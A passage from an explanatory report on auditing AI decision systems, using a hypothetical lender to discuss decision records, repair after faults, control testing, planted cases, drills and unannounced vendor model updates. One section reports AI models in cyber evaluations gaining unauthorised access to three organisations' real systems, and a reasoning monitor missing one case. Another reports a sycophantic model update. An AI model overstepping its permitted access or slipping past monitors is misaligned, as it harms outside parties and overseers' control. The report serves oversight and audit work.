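- the inputs as they stood at the time, including the customer's credit file;
- the versions of the model, prompt, thresholds and checks;
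- each tool that the system called, and what the tool returned;
- the output, the confidence score and any human approval;
- the action taken in other systems, with a reference number that staff can use to reverse it.

Each decision record should include a copy of the credit data used, rather than a link to the credit file, which may have changed by the time anyone looks. At 20 kilobytes each, records of a million decisions a day would need about 20 gigabytes of daily storage, which is cheap. An agent that takes forty steps may need many times more. The records also contain sensitive personal data, so the lender must restrict access and justify how long it keeps them.

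Many organisations may find that their AI agents leave less detailed records than their staff did. Josh Robinson, chief audit executive at the space-station company Vast Space, told a software vendor's conference that auditors could once follow people's judgement through handwritten notes, tick marks, emails and Slack messages, but that with AI agents "that has all been removed from the equation" (Anthony, 2026, *NetSuite, AI agents and the new audit assurance gap*). His remedy is to apply the auditor's usual tests of completeness and accuracy to every step in an agent's work.

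With good records, the lender can rerun all 1.5 million cases through the restored version and look for decisions that change. If two runs of the same version normally disagree on 0.2% of cases, the comparison will also flag about 3,000 decisions unrelated to the fault. Running the flagged cases several times would remove many of these. The comparison will still miss any case that both versions get wrong.

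The search should start at the release that introduced the fault, which may be well before the alarm. In 2025 some Waymo cars began to pull away from stopped school buses too early. Waymo had widely deployed the faulty software in mid-September. The company's monitoring picked up an incident on 22 September, but Waymo only later identified it as the first known case of the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo used each vehicle's software information to work out that 3,067 were affected.

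### Repairing the damage

Restoring the lender's model does not undo the effects of the 30,000 wrong decisions on account ledgers, credit records and customers' lives. The restored model may even add to the harm if it treats a recent refusal as a warning sign, because the wrongful refusals from those 36 hours will then count against the same customers when they apply again. The lender has to mark those decisions as void wherever its systems use them, including in the data for training its next model.

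Suppose the wrong decisions consist of 24,000 credit limit cuts, 5,700 refusals and 300 payment holds. Staff should release the holds first, because a late rent payment does more harm with every hour of delay. Software can restore the credit limits in bulk. If each refusal takes 30 minutes to correct and each hold takes an hour, including a call to the customer, the refusals and holds will take 3,150 hours, or about four weeks for 20 people.

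The lender should pay standard compensation without waiting for claims. If only 30% of the affected customers complained, a scheme based on complaints would reach 9,000 people and leave out 21,000. Customers with larger losses, such as a house purchase that fell through, need individual assessment.

Repair took far longer after Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits. The New Daily (2026) reports that the scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money between 2015 and 2019. It could spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, so someone who worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have earned wages while claiming.

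Legal challenges by recipients helped to expose the fault, and de Silva, in *Robodebt scandal*, dates the finding that the scheme was unlawful to 2019. Two pages from the agency that runs the payments, Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, set out most of what followed:

- **Late 2020:** The government paid most of the refunds covered by the first settlement.
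- **June 2021:** The Federal Court approved that settlement.
- **September 2022:** Eligible people shared about A$112 million, which the agency calculated much like interest on the money they had repaid.
- **September 2024:** The claimants' lawyers appealed. SBS notes that the 2021 settlement had not taken account of information that a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, later uncovered.
- **23 June 2026:** The court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

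The lawyers expected to start paying this money before the end of 2026, up to 11 years after the first false debts. A lender that deleted its decision records after a month would not have the records needed for a repair so many years later.

The agency could identify eligible people because it sent them notices. Even so, the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who failed to register by 6 March 2026 would lose the right to compensation. About 125,000 people registered, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The payments could also have counted as income and reduced some recipients' current benefits. The government planned to change the law to prevent this, according to the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

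Money could not undo the worst effects. The New Daily reports that some people went into extreme debt, went without food or took their own lives. InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money".

### Actions that nobody can reverse

Many of the lender's actions are reversible in its own computers but not in their consequences:

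| Wrong action | What the lender can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit cut | Restore the limit | A card declined at a pharmacy |
| Payment hold | Release the payment and refund late fees | A lost deposit on a flat |
| Loan refusal | Offer the loan again | A dearer loan from someone else |
| Unaffordable loan | Waive interest or write off debt | Months of financial strain |
| Payment to a fraudster | Try to recall it and compensate the victim | Money the lender never recovers |
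| Customer's data shown to a stranger | Ask the stranger to delete it | Knowledge the stranger keeps |

How fast the lender must act depends on how many wrong decisions do lasting harm:

lasting harms = wrong decisions per hour × share that do lasting harm × hours until the system stops

If 3% of the wrong decisions do lasting harm, the 36-hour fault causes about 833 × 0.03 × 36 ≈ 900 cases of lasting harm. To keep the number below 10, the lender would have to stop the system within 24 minutes, which is too soon for a committee to meet. Only a preventive control can meet the objective when a single case is unacceptable, as with showing one customer's data to another, because even an instant stop comes after the first error.

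People can approve irreversible actions in advance if there are few of them. Reviewing 1,000 actions a day at five minutes each would take about 83 hours each day and need roughly ten full-time staff.

Organisations can also delay the irreversible part of an action. The lender might cut a customer's credit limit at once but wait 48 hours before reporting the new limit to credit agencies. If it corrected a wrong limit within that time, other lenders would never see it. Delays work less well for loans and payments, because the customer may need the money today.

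### Finding the cause and changing the control

An investigation should explain why the fault arose and why the existing controls missed it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

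It is clearer why OpenAI missed the warning. It had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Its other test results were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates before general release.

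When changes interact, undoing them one at a time may not reveal the cause. The lender can instead replay affected applications with different combinations of the changes switched on. Three changes make eight combinations, which is manageable, but ten make 1,024. Smaller releases are easier to investigate and have fewer interactions that could cause problems.

A change can also expose a fault in an unchanged part of the system. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 a new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software then wrongly classed some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and they set off again. Waymo fixed this by giving priority to waiting for the bus. The lender should likewise retest every check that uses an output it has changed, such as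 an income estimate.

### Testing before the system resumes

By the rule of three, about 150 tests without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below the 2% seen during the incident. Showing that the system meets the lender's limit of 1 in 100,000 would still take about 300,000 tests without an error. The 30,000 wrong decisions are useful as extra tests. Engineers can develop the fix using 20,000 of them and keep the other 10,000 hidden until the end, to check whether it works on cases they did not design it for.

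Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones came back after it restricted service, updated its software and resumed. The first part of this timeline comes from Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the autumn incidents, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports the ban.

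| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
| 20 April | Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the incidents, and restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational fixes |
| 18 May | Seven cars entered freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
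| 19 May | The committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until it could find and address the causes |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall, a week after asking for more information |
| 16 June | Waymo began updating the software |
| 25 June | Freeway service began to resume |
| 29 June | All vehicles capable of driverless operation had the new software |
| 1 October to 9 November | Cars entered closed lanes in 11 more incidents |
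| 11 November | California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |

Waymo contained the problem within a day of the May incidents but needed 37 days to start resuming service. The filing doesn't explain how the company learned of the incidents. It attributes them to the cars putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. The update addressed both faults and also slowed the cars when they might be in a construction zone. About three months after the restart, cars were entering closed lanes again.

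Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents. If a car had hit a construction worker, no later update could have repaired the harm. The company stopped freeway trips nationwide and issued another recall of all 4,488 of its vehicles, but by 30 November it had no final remedy. In California, Waymo no longer decides alone when to resume. The state's restriction will remain until the company corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

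It was also unclear whether the school bus fix worked. Waymo finished installing it on 17 November 2025. The Robot Report describes a letter in which Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passes, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem. On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate and said most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

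Such a fix is hard to confirm quickly, as a rough calculation shows. Waymo knew of 12 police citations for the original fault over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. To rule out a rate that high, the whole fleet would have to drive about 3.6 million miles without a citation, which would take nearly two weeks. Showing that the fix had cut the rate by 90% would take about 18 weeks without one, or longer if that period included school holidays.

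## Testing whether the controls themselves work

Waiting for incidents is a slow way to find out whether a control works, as Waymo's school bus fix shows, and it can be misleading. If the lender counts few serious errors in March, its filters may have worked well, but the model may also have made unusually few errors that month, or the monitor that counts errors may have stopped running. The PCAOB therefore requires auditors to test a control directly before concluding that it works, even if they found no errors in the accounts.

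### How an auditor tests a control

An auditor usually starts with the design. The lender's rule, for example, sends an application to a human reviewer if the model's confidence is below 90%. The auditor picks an application that scored 84% and follows it from the customer's form to the decision letter, using the same screens and documents as the staff. At each important step she asks what the procedure requires and what happens to other kinds of application. If a reviewer mentions that the system goes ahead with its own decision when nobody opens the case within four hours, she has found a design flaw. It is a flaw even if no case has ever waited that long, because the PCAOB judges a flaw by the errors it could let through.

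For a low-risk control, this walkthrough may also be enough to show that the control operates properly. A riskier control needs more evidence, and the PCAOB ranks the available tests from weakest to strongest:

- **Inquiry:** The auditor asks reviewers whether they see every low-confidence application. Their answers are never enough on their own.
- **Observation:** She watches them work, although they may take more care while she is there.
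- **Inspection:** She reads the records of past cases, looking for a reviewer's name, a time and a reason. Such records can exist without a real review, as Cigna's 1.2-second denials show.
- **Re-performance:** She repeats the check on past cases herself and compares the results.

Re-performance is less conclusive when the control is an AI filter, because the filter may give two different answers about the same letter. The auditor needs to know how often this happens when the filter hasn't changed. If it happens in 0.2% of cases, a sample of 25 has about a 5% chance of containing a mismatch caused only by this variation.

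### What a clean sample shows

The PCAOB's standard sets no sample size. By convention, auditors often test 25 to 60 items for a control that runs many times a day. Suppose the auditor tests 25 and finds no failures. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, but at 90% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with this result is:

(1 − *p*)^25 = 0.10, so *p* = 1 − 0.10^(1/25) ≈ 8.8%

For a control that the lender applies to every decision, that allows up to 88,000 failures a day:

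| Items tested | Failures found | Highest failure rate, at 90% confidence | Failures a day this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0 | 8.8% | 88,000 |
| 25 | 1 | 14.7% | 147,000 |
| 60 | 0 | 3.8% | 38,000 |
| 2,300 | 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Most of these failures would do no harm, because most decisions are good without any check. But if a control failed on a random 8.8% of decisions and caught every error in the rest, about 35 of the system's 400 serious errors a day would reach customers, and the limit is 10. To stay within that limit, the control could fail on at most 2.5% of decisions. An auditor would need 91 test items with no failures to support that rate, or about 450 if the control caught only 98% of the errors it examined.

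A sample of 450 decisions is practical to test, but failures often come in bursts, which a random sample can miss. If a software release switches the control off for a weekend, 2 million decisions go unchecked, including about 800 serious errors. A random sample of 25 decisions from the whole year has a 13% chance of including any from that weekend, and a sample of 450 has a 92% chance. If the outage lasts two hours, the chance with 450 decisions is only 10%, and about 33 serious errors go unchecked.

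The convention makes more sense in accounting. If a clerk approves 200 invoices a day and fails to check 8.8% of them, fewer than 18 go unchecked, and most of those are correct. The PCAOB also requires auditors to test the figures in the accounts, however well the controls perform.

### The shortcut for automated controls

A program applies the same rules every time, so auditors can often test an automated control with one example of each kind of case. The PCAOB also lets them rely on that test in later years, a strategy it calls benchmarking. To do so, the auditor must verify that the control has not changed since the last test. The company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations must also be effective and continue to be tested.

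The lender's ban on holds above $5,000 suits this approach. The auditor tries a hold of $5,000 and one of $5,001, and confirms that the payment system accepts the first and rejects the second. The following year she checks that nobody has altered the code or the limit. She needs to check both because a control can depend on data outside the program, as in the PCAOB's example of an interest calculation that relies on a table of rates.

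Benchmarking, in which auditors rely on an earlier test of a control as long as the control hasn't changed, doesn't suit an AI filter. Even if nobody changes the filter, one test doesn't show that it is reliable, because a filter that misses 5% of bad refusal letters will pass a test with one bad letter 95% of the time. Auditors sometimes check for changes using a report of when programmers last compiled each program, but that report would not show a new prompt or a different document for the model to consult. The PCAOB considers benchmarking especially effective for purchased software that the buyer cannot modify. A lender can't modify a model on a supplier's servers either, but the supplier can do so overnight.

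Even a frozen model can perform badly when its inputs change. The PCAOB recognises a simple version of this problem, in which a control designed for positive amounts stops working when staff start posting negative ones. At the lender, a filter that works well on payslips might fail when applicants start sending screenshots from a delivery app.

The lender can keep using benchmarking for fixed limits and case-routing rules. For the AI filter, it can record a digital fingerprint of the model, prompt and settings, then check every day that the current fingerprint matches. A match shows that these files have not changed, but not that the filter still catches as many errors.

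### Testing every decision

The lender has a record of every decision, so software can test all of them against any fixed rule. Each hour it could compare new decisions with the filter's log and list any that the filter did not check. The lender would then have discovered the weekend outage within an hour. The software could also check that no hold exceeded $5,000 and that a reviewer opened every low-confidence application before the decision took effect.

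These tests depend on complete records. If a fault routes some decisions around both the filter and the decision log, comparing the two will not reveal those decisions. The lender should therefore also compare its decision log with another system's records. If the payment system shows 2,013 holds and the decision log shows 2,000, someone has to find out why the log is missing 13.

Testing every decision this way shows that the filter ran, but not that its results were correct. To measure its accuracy, the lender needs cases with known answers.

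### Planting known bad cases

Suppose an auditor adds 100 invented cases a day, each with a known serious error, to those the lender's monitor screens. A monitor that catches 95% of serious errors will miss about five of them. If its catch rate falls to 80%, it will miss about 20, and the lender will probably notice the same day. With only real errors to go on, the lender would probably take much longer to notice. If there were 10 a day, the monitor would flag eight on average instead of 9.5, and managers might mistake the drop for an improvement in the system.

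Planted cases can test people too. If the auditor gave one planted case a day to each of the 104 reviewers who examine the lender's flags, she would have 520 results in five working days, enough to estimate the reviewers' overall catch rate to within about 4 percentage points. The planted errors might also keep reviewers alert, since they seldom see a real one.

The method has several pitfalls:

- Reviewers or models may recognise planted cases, for example because the invented customers all opened their accounts on the same day.
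- A planted decision could do real harm if it reached a customer or a credit agency. The lender needs a final block that works from a hidden list of planted cases, and must keep them out of its error counts and training data.
- A monitor that flags everything will catch every planted case. The auditor should therefore also plant correct decisions that look suspicious.
- As with any test on known errors, the catch rate applies only to errors like the planted ones.

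The person who built a monitor should not choose its test cases, because she will tend to think of the errors she designed it to catch.

### Drills of stopping and rolling back

A written plan for stopping the system may name an engineer who has left or a fallback that no longer works. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) recommends testing whether logs capture what matters, whether alerts give staff something to act on, and whether response teams can contain a problem in live conditions.

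The lender could hold a drill every month, sometimes at night and without warning the people on duty. The auditor plants enough serious errors to trigger the automatic pause, then times each step until the fallback takes over. Staff restore the earlier version and rerun the baseline cases to confirm the system behaves as it did before. They also account for every decision that was in progress when the system stopped. A ten-minute stop delays about 7,000 decisions, so the lender might run most drills on a small share of its traffic and stop everything only once or twice a year. A partial drill won't show whether the fallback can handle a full day's volume.

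Drills are better at finding faults than at proving reliability. If the lender met its target of stopping the system within 24 minutes in all ten drills, it could claim with 90% confidence only that it would miss the target less than 21% of the time. Reducing that figure to 10% would take 22 drills without a miss, or almost two years of monthly drills. Any change to the system or the team during that time would weaken the evidence from earlier drills.

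### How often to test

A control that is tested once a year could stay broken for almost a year. If all the lender's filters failed just after the annual test and nothing else revealed the problem, about 146,000 serious errors would reach customers before the next test. With hourly tests, the number would be about 17.

Fixed controls are easy to test every hour. Software can request a hold of $5,001 on a dummy account and raise an alarm if the payment system accepts it. Gomez and colleagues say that continuous auditing finds weaknesses fastest and spares staff repeated requests for records. However, it is expensive to set up and needs skills that many audit teams lack. It also creates what they call a potential "infinite regress", because someone has to check the audit software as well. The lender can deal with part of this by regularly breaking a control on purpose in a test copy of the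 system and checking that the audit software reports the failure.

Some things cannot be tested hourly and don't need to be. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose matching the frequency of audits to the speed of change. Their January 2026 proposal concerns companies that develop the most capable AI models, but the lender could apply it like this:

| Speed of change | What the lender would test | When |
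|---|---|---|
| Slow | Who may stop the system, how staff report problems, the incident plan | Once or twice a year |
| Occasional, in large steps | A new model, a new type of decision, the response to an incident | At each event |
| Constant | Settings, skipped checks, the monitor's catch rate | Continuously, by software |

Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically. Each certificate would state the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and what would count as a material change. After such a change, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until someone reviewed it. This is close to Srivastava's evidence register, except that outsiders would rely on the result. The proposal does not specify how large a change must be to count as material. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that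 AI auditors have not agreed on any.

Gomez and colleagues reach similar conclusions about internal audits at AI companies. They expect evidence about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Evidence about systems such as access controls lasts longer, and evidence about governance lasts longest. They cite an average of about 110 days between major model releases, so an annual audit of a model could be three releases out of date. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, about half the time between releases.

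More frequent audits also take staff away from safety work, so Gomez and colleagues would audit quarterly or half-yearly only in the highest-risk areas or after a serious incident. Auditing only the parts that change slowly would cost less but could miss the real problem. For example, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and incident procedures but left known software flaws unpatched, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

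Both papers base their arguments on practice in other industries, and neither reports a trial comparing audit schedules. How often to audit each kind of control therefore remains a matter of judgement.

### An isolation control that was not in force

In summer 2026 Anthropic discovered that a control it relied on was not working. It had been testing its models' cybersecurity skills in simulated networks that were supposed to be isolated from the internet. An outside company had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

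The isolation was sensibly designed but failed in operation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on the configuration of the environment. It lacked other protections, such as monitoring that could intervene in real time and a process for verifying the isolation. It had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of the test records afterwards. The company now asks testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. Trying to open an outside web page before each test would probably have exposed the fault.

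The search for other incidents shows how hard it is to identify all the records that need checking. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, the company first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, staff found more such records that were missing from this set, including one of a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

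The four known incidents tested the search much as planted cases would, but there were only four. If the search caught only 47% of such incidents, it would still have about a 5% chance of finding all four. The search's designers also knew about these incidents, so it may be worse at finding different ones.

Anthropic also tested its monitors on the incidents and reports that its new live monitors reliably catch this kind of behaviour. However, new monitors that read models' reasoning after the event would have missed one incident, because the model's reasoning led them to wrongly treat the environment as simulated. A monitor at the lender could make the same mistake if it read the system's reasons for a refusal without checking them against the customer's file.

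Anthropic attributes the incidents to misaligned behaviour by the models as well as to the open connection, but believes they would not have happened if the isolation had worked. It has agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate independently, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

### Who should do the testing

The team that owns the lender's system knows it best and can test it most often, but also has the most to lose from a bad result. A separate risk department can set the limits and choose the planted cases, but if it also approved the design, it will be checking its own judgement. Internal auditors work for the lender but report to its board, while outside auditors work for another organisation. Each group can use the others' tests as long as it repeats some of them. Under the PCAOB's rules, outside auditors may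 rely on work by a company's staff if they are competent and objective, but must do more of the work themselves as the risk increases.

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit team. Employees understand the company and can see sensitive information without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm looks more independent, but knows less about the systems and may want to sell the company consulting. They think a mixed team, in which a permanent head of audit brings in specialists, offers the best balance, although it takes more coordination. The British bank Monzo started with an outside firm, moved to a mixed team, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

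Brundage and colleagues think internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance. They propose that lead auditors have no direct stake in the company they audit, that audit firms avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue, that people wait before moving between an audit firm and its client, and that payment not depend on the audit's result. An auditor who hopes to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues also want research into ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the companies they audit.

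Independent assessors can do little without access to the information they need. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which differ partly in how far auditors have to take the company's word. The lowest level matches the best current practice in AI. The two highest are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, also favour outside assessors but acknowledge that these assessors may not get critical data. Their method includes interviewing people ranging from leaders to affected communities and examining the system's results. They tried it on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. The early results were encouraging, but the trial was too small to show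 that the method makes systems safer.

Surveys suggest that many internal audit teams are not ready for this work. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit teams include AI assessments in their plans. But a survey by the software vendor Optro found that only 28% of audit leaders were confident that their teams could audit AI risks effectively. It also found that 63% of organisations had no formal framework for governing AI or statement of how much AI risk they would accept, so their auditors would have no agreed limit to test against.

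Auditors' own use of AI is widespread but informal. Markovic (2026), in *Most chief audit executives can't tell you what AI is worth yet*, reports polls by the research firm Gartner in which 93% of audit leaders and auditors said they used AI to some extent. Only 15% said their department had formal uses of AI that were a routine part of its audits. More used it for drafting (60%) than for audit testing (about 30%), where a mistake could change the auditor's conclusion about a control. The 93% figure comes from a webinar poll (Gartner, 2026), so respondents may have been unusually interested in the subject.

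Some internal audit teams are also short of money. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of internal audit in late 2025, and 30% said their funding was insufficient, up from 22% a year earlier. The lender might be better placed, because 40% of audit teams in financial services had their budgets increased and only 9% had them cut. Most heads of audit reported to a board or its audit committee on their work, but in listed and privately held companies outside finance they usually reported to the chief financial officer on administrative matters. This could be awkward if an audit criticised a system that the finance department ran.

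These surveys covered auditors' tools, confidence and budgets, but did not measure how often auditors find a broken control. The lender's board could measure this by having someone secretly disable a few controls in a test copy of the system before an audit, and counting how many the auditors find.

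## When another company supplies and changes the model

Suppose the lender's system uses a language model rented from another company, the provider, and run on the provider's servers. The lender, which uses the model under its own authority, is the deployer. An auditor can switch off one of the lender's own filters to see whether anyone notices, but she can't do that to the provider's model, and she may not learn when the provider changes it.

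### What each side can see

The provider knows when it retrains the model, tightens a safety filter or moves customers to different hardware, but not that one of the lender's self-employed customers then missed a rent payment. The lender learns of the missed payment, perhaps two weeks later, but can't tell whether a new model, a new filter or chance caused it.

Rao and colleagues found the same split in their work for NIST. Developers often don't know how people use their models unless deployers monitor this and report back. Reporting back can be difficult because activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent. The lender could avoid some of this difficulty by reporting aggregate figures instead of customers' files. For example, it could tell the provider that the refusal rate for self-employed applicants rose from 30% to 38% on 3 June.

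An organisation may buy a model through a third company rather than directly from its developer. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters by default that OpenAI's own service does not, so the same model can behave differently on each. A lender that reads OpenAI's test results but buys the model through Azure is using a system those tests did not cover.

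### How an unannounced update undoes the evidence

An update by the provider affects three things the lender relies on:

- **Tests.** The lender's 300,000 clean tests apply only to the old version.
- **Thresholds.** Suppose the lender sends the least confident 1% of decisions, or 10,000 a day, to reviewers. An update makes the model more confident, and only 4,000 now fall below the threshold. If 1 in 200 of the other 6,000 is seriously wrong, up to 30 more serious errors a day reach customers. Managers see only a shorter queue.
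- **Baselines.** The old baseline describes a model that is no longer in use, so a lender that doesn't know about the update may spend weeks looking for a change in its customers.

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) ran a fairness audit that asked language models whether, and how much, to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Facchini repeated the audit, running it in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total. By the second round, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth was available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The retired models' successors had the same preference to different degrees.

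The 2025 audit therefore still gave the right direction of this bias but the wrong size, and a lender with a tolerance of 2 percentage points needs to know the size. The lender can't always rely on the direction either. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models on pairs of job applications and found that racial bias in hiring reversed direction between model generations.

A model's behaviour can also change within weeks. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares two tests of ChatGPT-5 under the same model name. In August 2025 the model showed roughly ten times as much negative behaviour as positive, and in October the ratio was roughly reversed. A real change in ChatGPT-5 seems the more likely explanation, because ChatGPT-4o scored about the same both times, although different teams ran the two tests and this might explain some of the difference.

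Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how often such changes happen. They sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first words or word fragments of its reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At that average rate, a service has about a 35% chance of changing within six months, which is how long the lender's entry in its evidence register lasts.

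The rate of detected changes varied by provider. Chauvin and colleagues found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services, which they observed for a combined 6.9 years. By the rule of three, that is still consistent with a change about every 2.3 years. Their method flags only large shifts and can't show what changed or whether decisions got worse. It also needs services to return probabilities, and only 23% of those they could reach on one large gateway did. When they asked four companies about suspected changes, two declined to give details and two did not reply.

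### Fixed versions and notice periods

Many model names point to whichever version is latest. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months. The lender can instead request a dated version that the provider promises not to change. All nine providers in their study offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which version each general name currently points to.

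A fixed version name doesn't prove that the model behind it hasn't changed. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider check whether the model answering a request is the one the provider tested for safety. They relied on public documents and ordinary access, so providers may have internal records that would show whether the two models match.

The provider may also change the filters, hidden instructions or hardware around a model without changing the model itself. Sometimes these changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) cites Anthropic's report on three bugs that affected Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 while the model's name stayed the same. One of them misrouted up to 16% of requests.

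Better proof is technically possible, as the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a digital fingerprint of its contents and keeps old versions available. The lender could also download a model and run it on its own computers. It would then control every change, but it would have to do the maintenance and security work itself. Renting a downloadable model from a host doesn't ensure that the model stays the same, since 34 of the 37 changes that Chauvin and colleagues detected were in such models.

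Providers eventually retire even fixed versions of a model, so the lender needs notice. Facchini found that providers promised between zero and six months' notice, in documents they could edit at any time. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

The lender can work out how much notice it needs. A team of ten needs about three and a half working days to check the full set of tests, and a staged release takes another 30 days. To allow time to fix problems, the lender might ask for three months' notice in its contract. It will still have to test the new version to find out how it treats customers.

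### Acceptance tests on every change

Chishti and colleagues propose that deployers treat each update as something they can refuse. The deployer writes down the behaviour it requires, groups its tests by type of risk, and sets a pass mark for each type. A person reviews any update that misses a pass mark, even if its overall score has improved. The lender might require every refusal letter to cite a real item in the customer's file, and separately require approval rates for each customer group to stay within tolerance.

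Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 programming tasks, running each task three to five times. Code for databases and logins stayed fairly stable, but tasks that required a strict data format often went wrong after a change of model. Claude Sonnet 4 once produced database code that passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. They suspect an unannounced change, but it could also be chance, because a model that fails a task 20% of the time will pass four runs in a row about 41% of the time.

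A simple measure of change is the share of test cases on which two versions reach different outcomes. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, writes it as:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the old version's outcome for case *x*, and *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*) is the new version's. Suppose the lender runs 10,000 past applications through both versions and 120 outcomes differ, so *D* is 1.2%. If 60 people lose an approval and 60 others gain one, the overall approval rate stays the same, but *D* counts all 120 changes. The lender can't tell from *D* which version was right. *D* also doesn't count applications that both versions refuse but for which the new version gives a false reason.

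If the system's ordinary variation between runs is 0.2%, about 20 of those 120 differences are unrelated to the update. Some models vary much more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which the same version gave different answers between runs on 2.8% or 7.0% of questions. At those rates, 10,000 cases would produce 280 to 700 differences without any update.

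The format of a test can also affect its result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant demographic effect after correction for multiple tests. But the models favoured the candidate listed first, an effect as large as any demographic effect in the study, and nearly always identified an obvious audit as a test. The lender should therefore vary the order within each test, use the same wording and set of orders for both versions, and make the cases look like ordinary applications.

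If an acceptance test finds no errors in 10,000 cases, the rule of three shows with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the lender's limit. The lender also can't refuse an update that the provider has already made under the same model name, unless it can switch to an older version or another model.

Contracts may also restrict testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers had terms that banned benchmarking or could plausibly be used to limit it. The lender should get written permission to test the model and show the results to its auditors and supervisors.

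### Dependency maps and readiness checks

The model is only one of the things that can change. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an AI agent that staff in an aerospace company's legal department built for themselves. When someone asked how the staff would find out if it stopped working, and who would be alerted, nobody knew.

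Levy and Berger propose that organisations list everything an agent depends on, then write a "readiness contract" setting out the minimum conditions for using it. Software checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes. It classifies any failure and sends it to a named owner. An important agent that fails a check may be restricted until someone fixes it. For the lender, part of the list might look like this:

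| Dependency | Who can change it | Scheduled check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Provider | Rerun 1,000 known applications | Errors on unusual applications |
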